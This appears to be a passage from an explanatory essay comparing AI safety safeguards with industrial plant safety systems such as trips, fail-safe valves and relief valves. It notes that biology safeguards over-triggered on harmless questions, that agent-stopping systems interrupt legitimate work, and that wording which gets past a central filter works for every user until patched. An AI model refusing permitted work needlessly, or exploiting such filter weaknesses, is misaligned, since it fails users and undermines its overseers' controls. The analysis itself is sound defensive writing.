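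A model also has no state as clearly safe as a closed feed valve. The closest equivalent to a trip may be the fallback in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), where a less capable model takes over after a user asks certain biology questions. Anthropic changed the safeguards in August 2026 because too many harmless questions triggered them, and reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Plants make a similar compromise when they choose two-out-of-three voting to avoid needless trips. OpenAI's system can pause or end an agent's work, and the company accepts that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could itself cause damage, as a needless trip can on a power grid.

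Fail-safe design helps only with faults that the system detects. Developers can make a system refuse requests whenever its filter crashes, just as the refinery's valve closes when a wire breaks. But a filter that misclassifies a harmful request as harmless keeps running and gives no sign of a fault.

AI developers can learn from attacks and respond to them more easily than plant operators can. Plants have almost no record of attacks on their safety systems, while a popular AI service probably faces attempts every day. Its developer can study the attempts it detects and update the filter for every user at once, but a refinery can't update its valves this way. The central filter has the same drawback as the shared passwords in Poland, since a request that gets past it once will work everywhere until the developer updates it.

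Some layers of protection can also be outside the computer. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions controls on equipment and reagents, which would still be in place after someone had gotten dangerous biological advice from a model. These controls are more like the refinery's relief valve than a third filter would be, because wording that gets past a filter doesn't help anyone obtain the materials.
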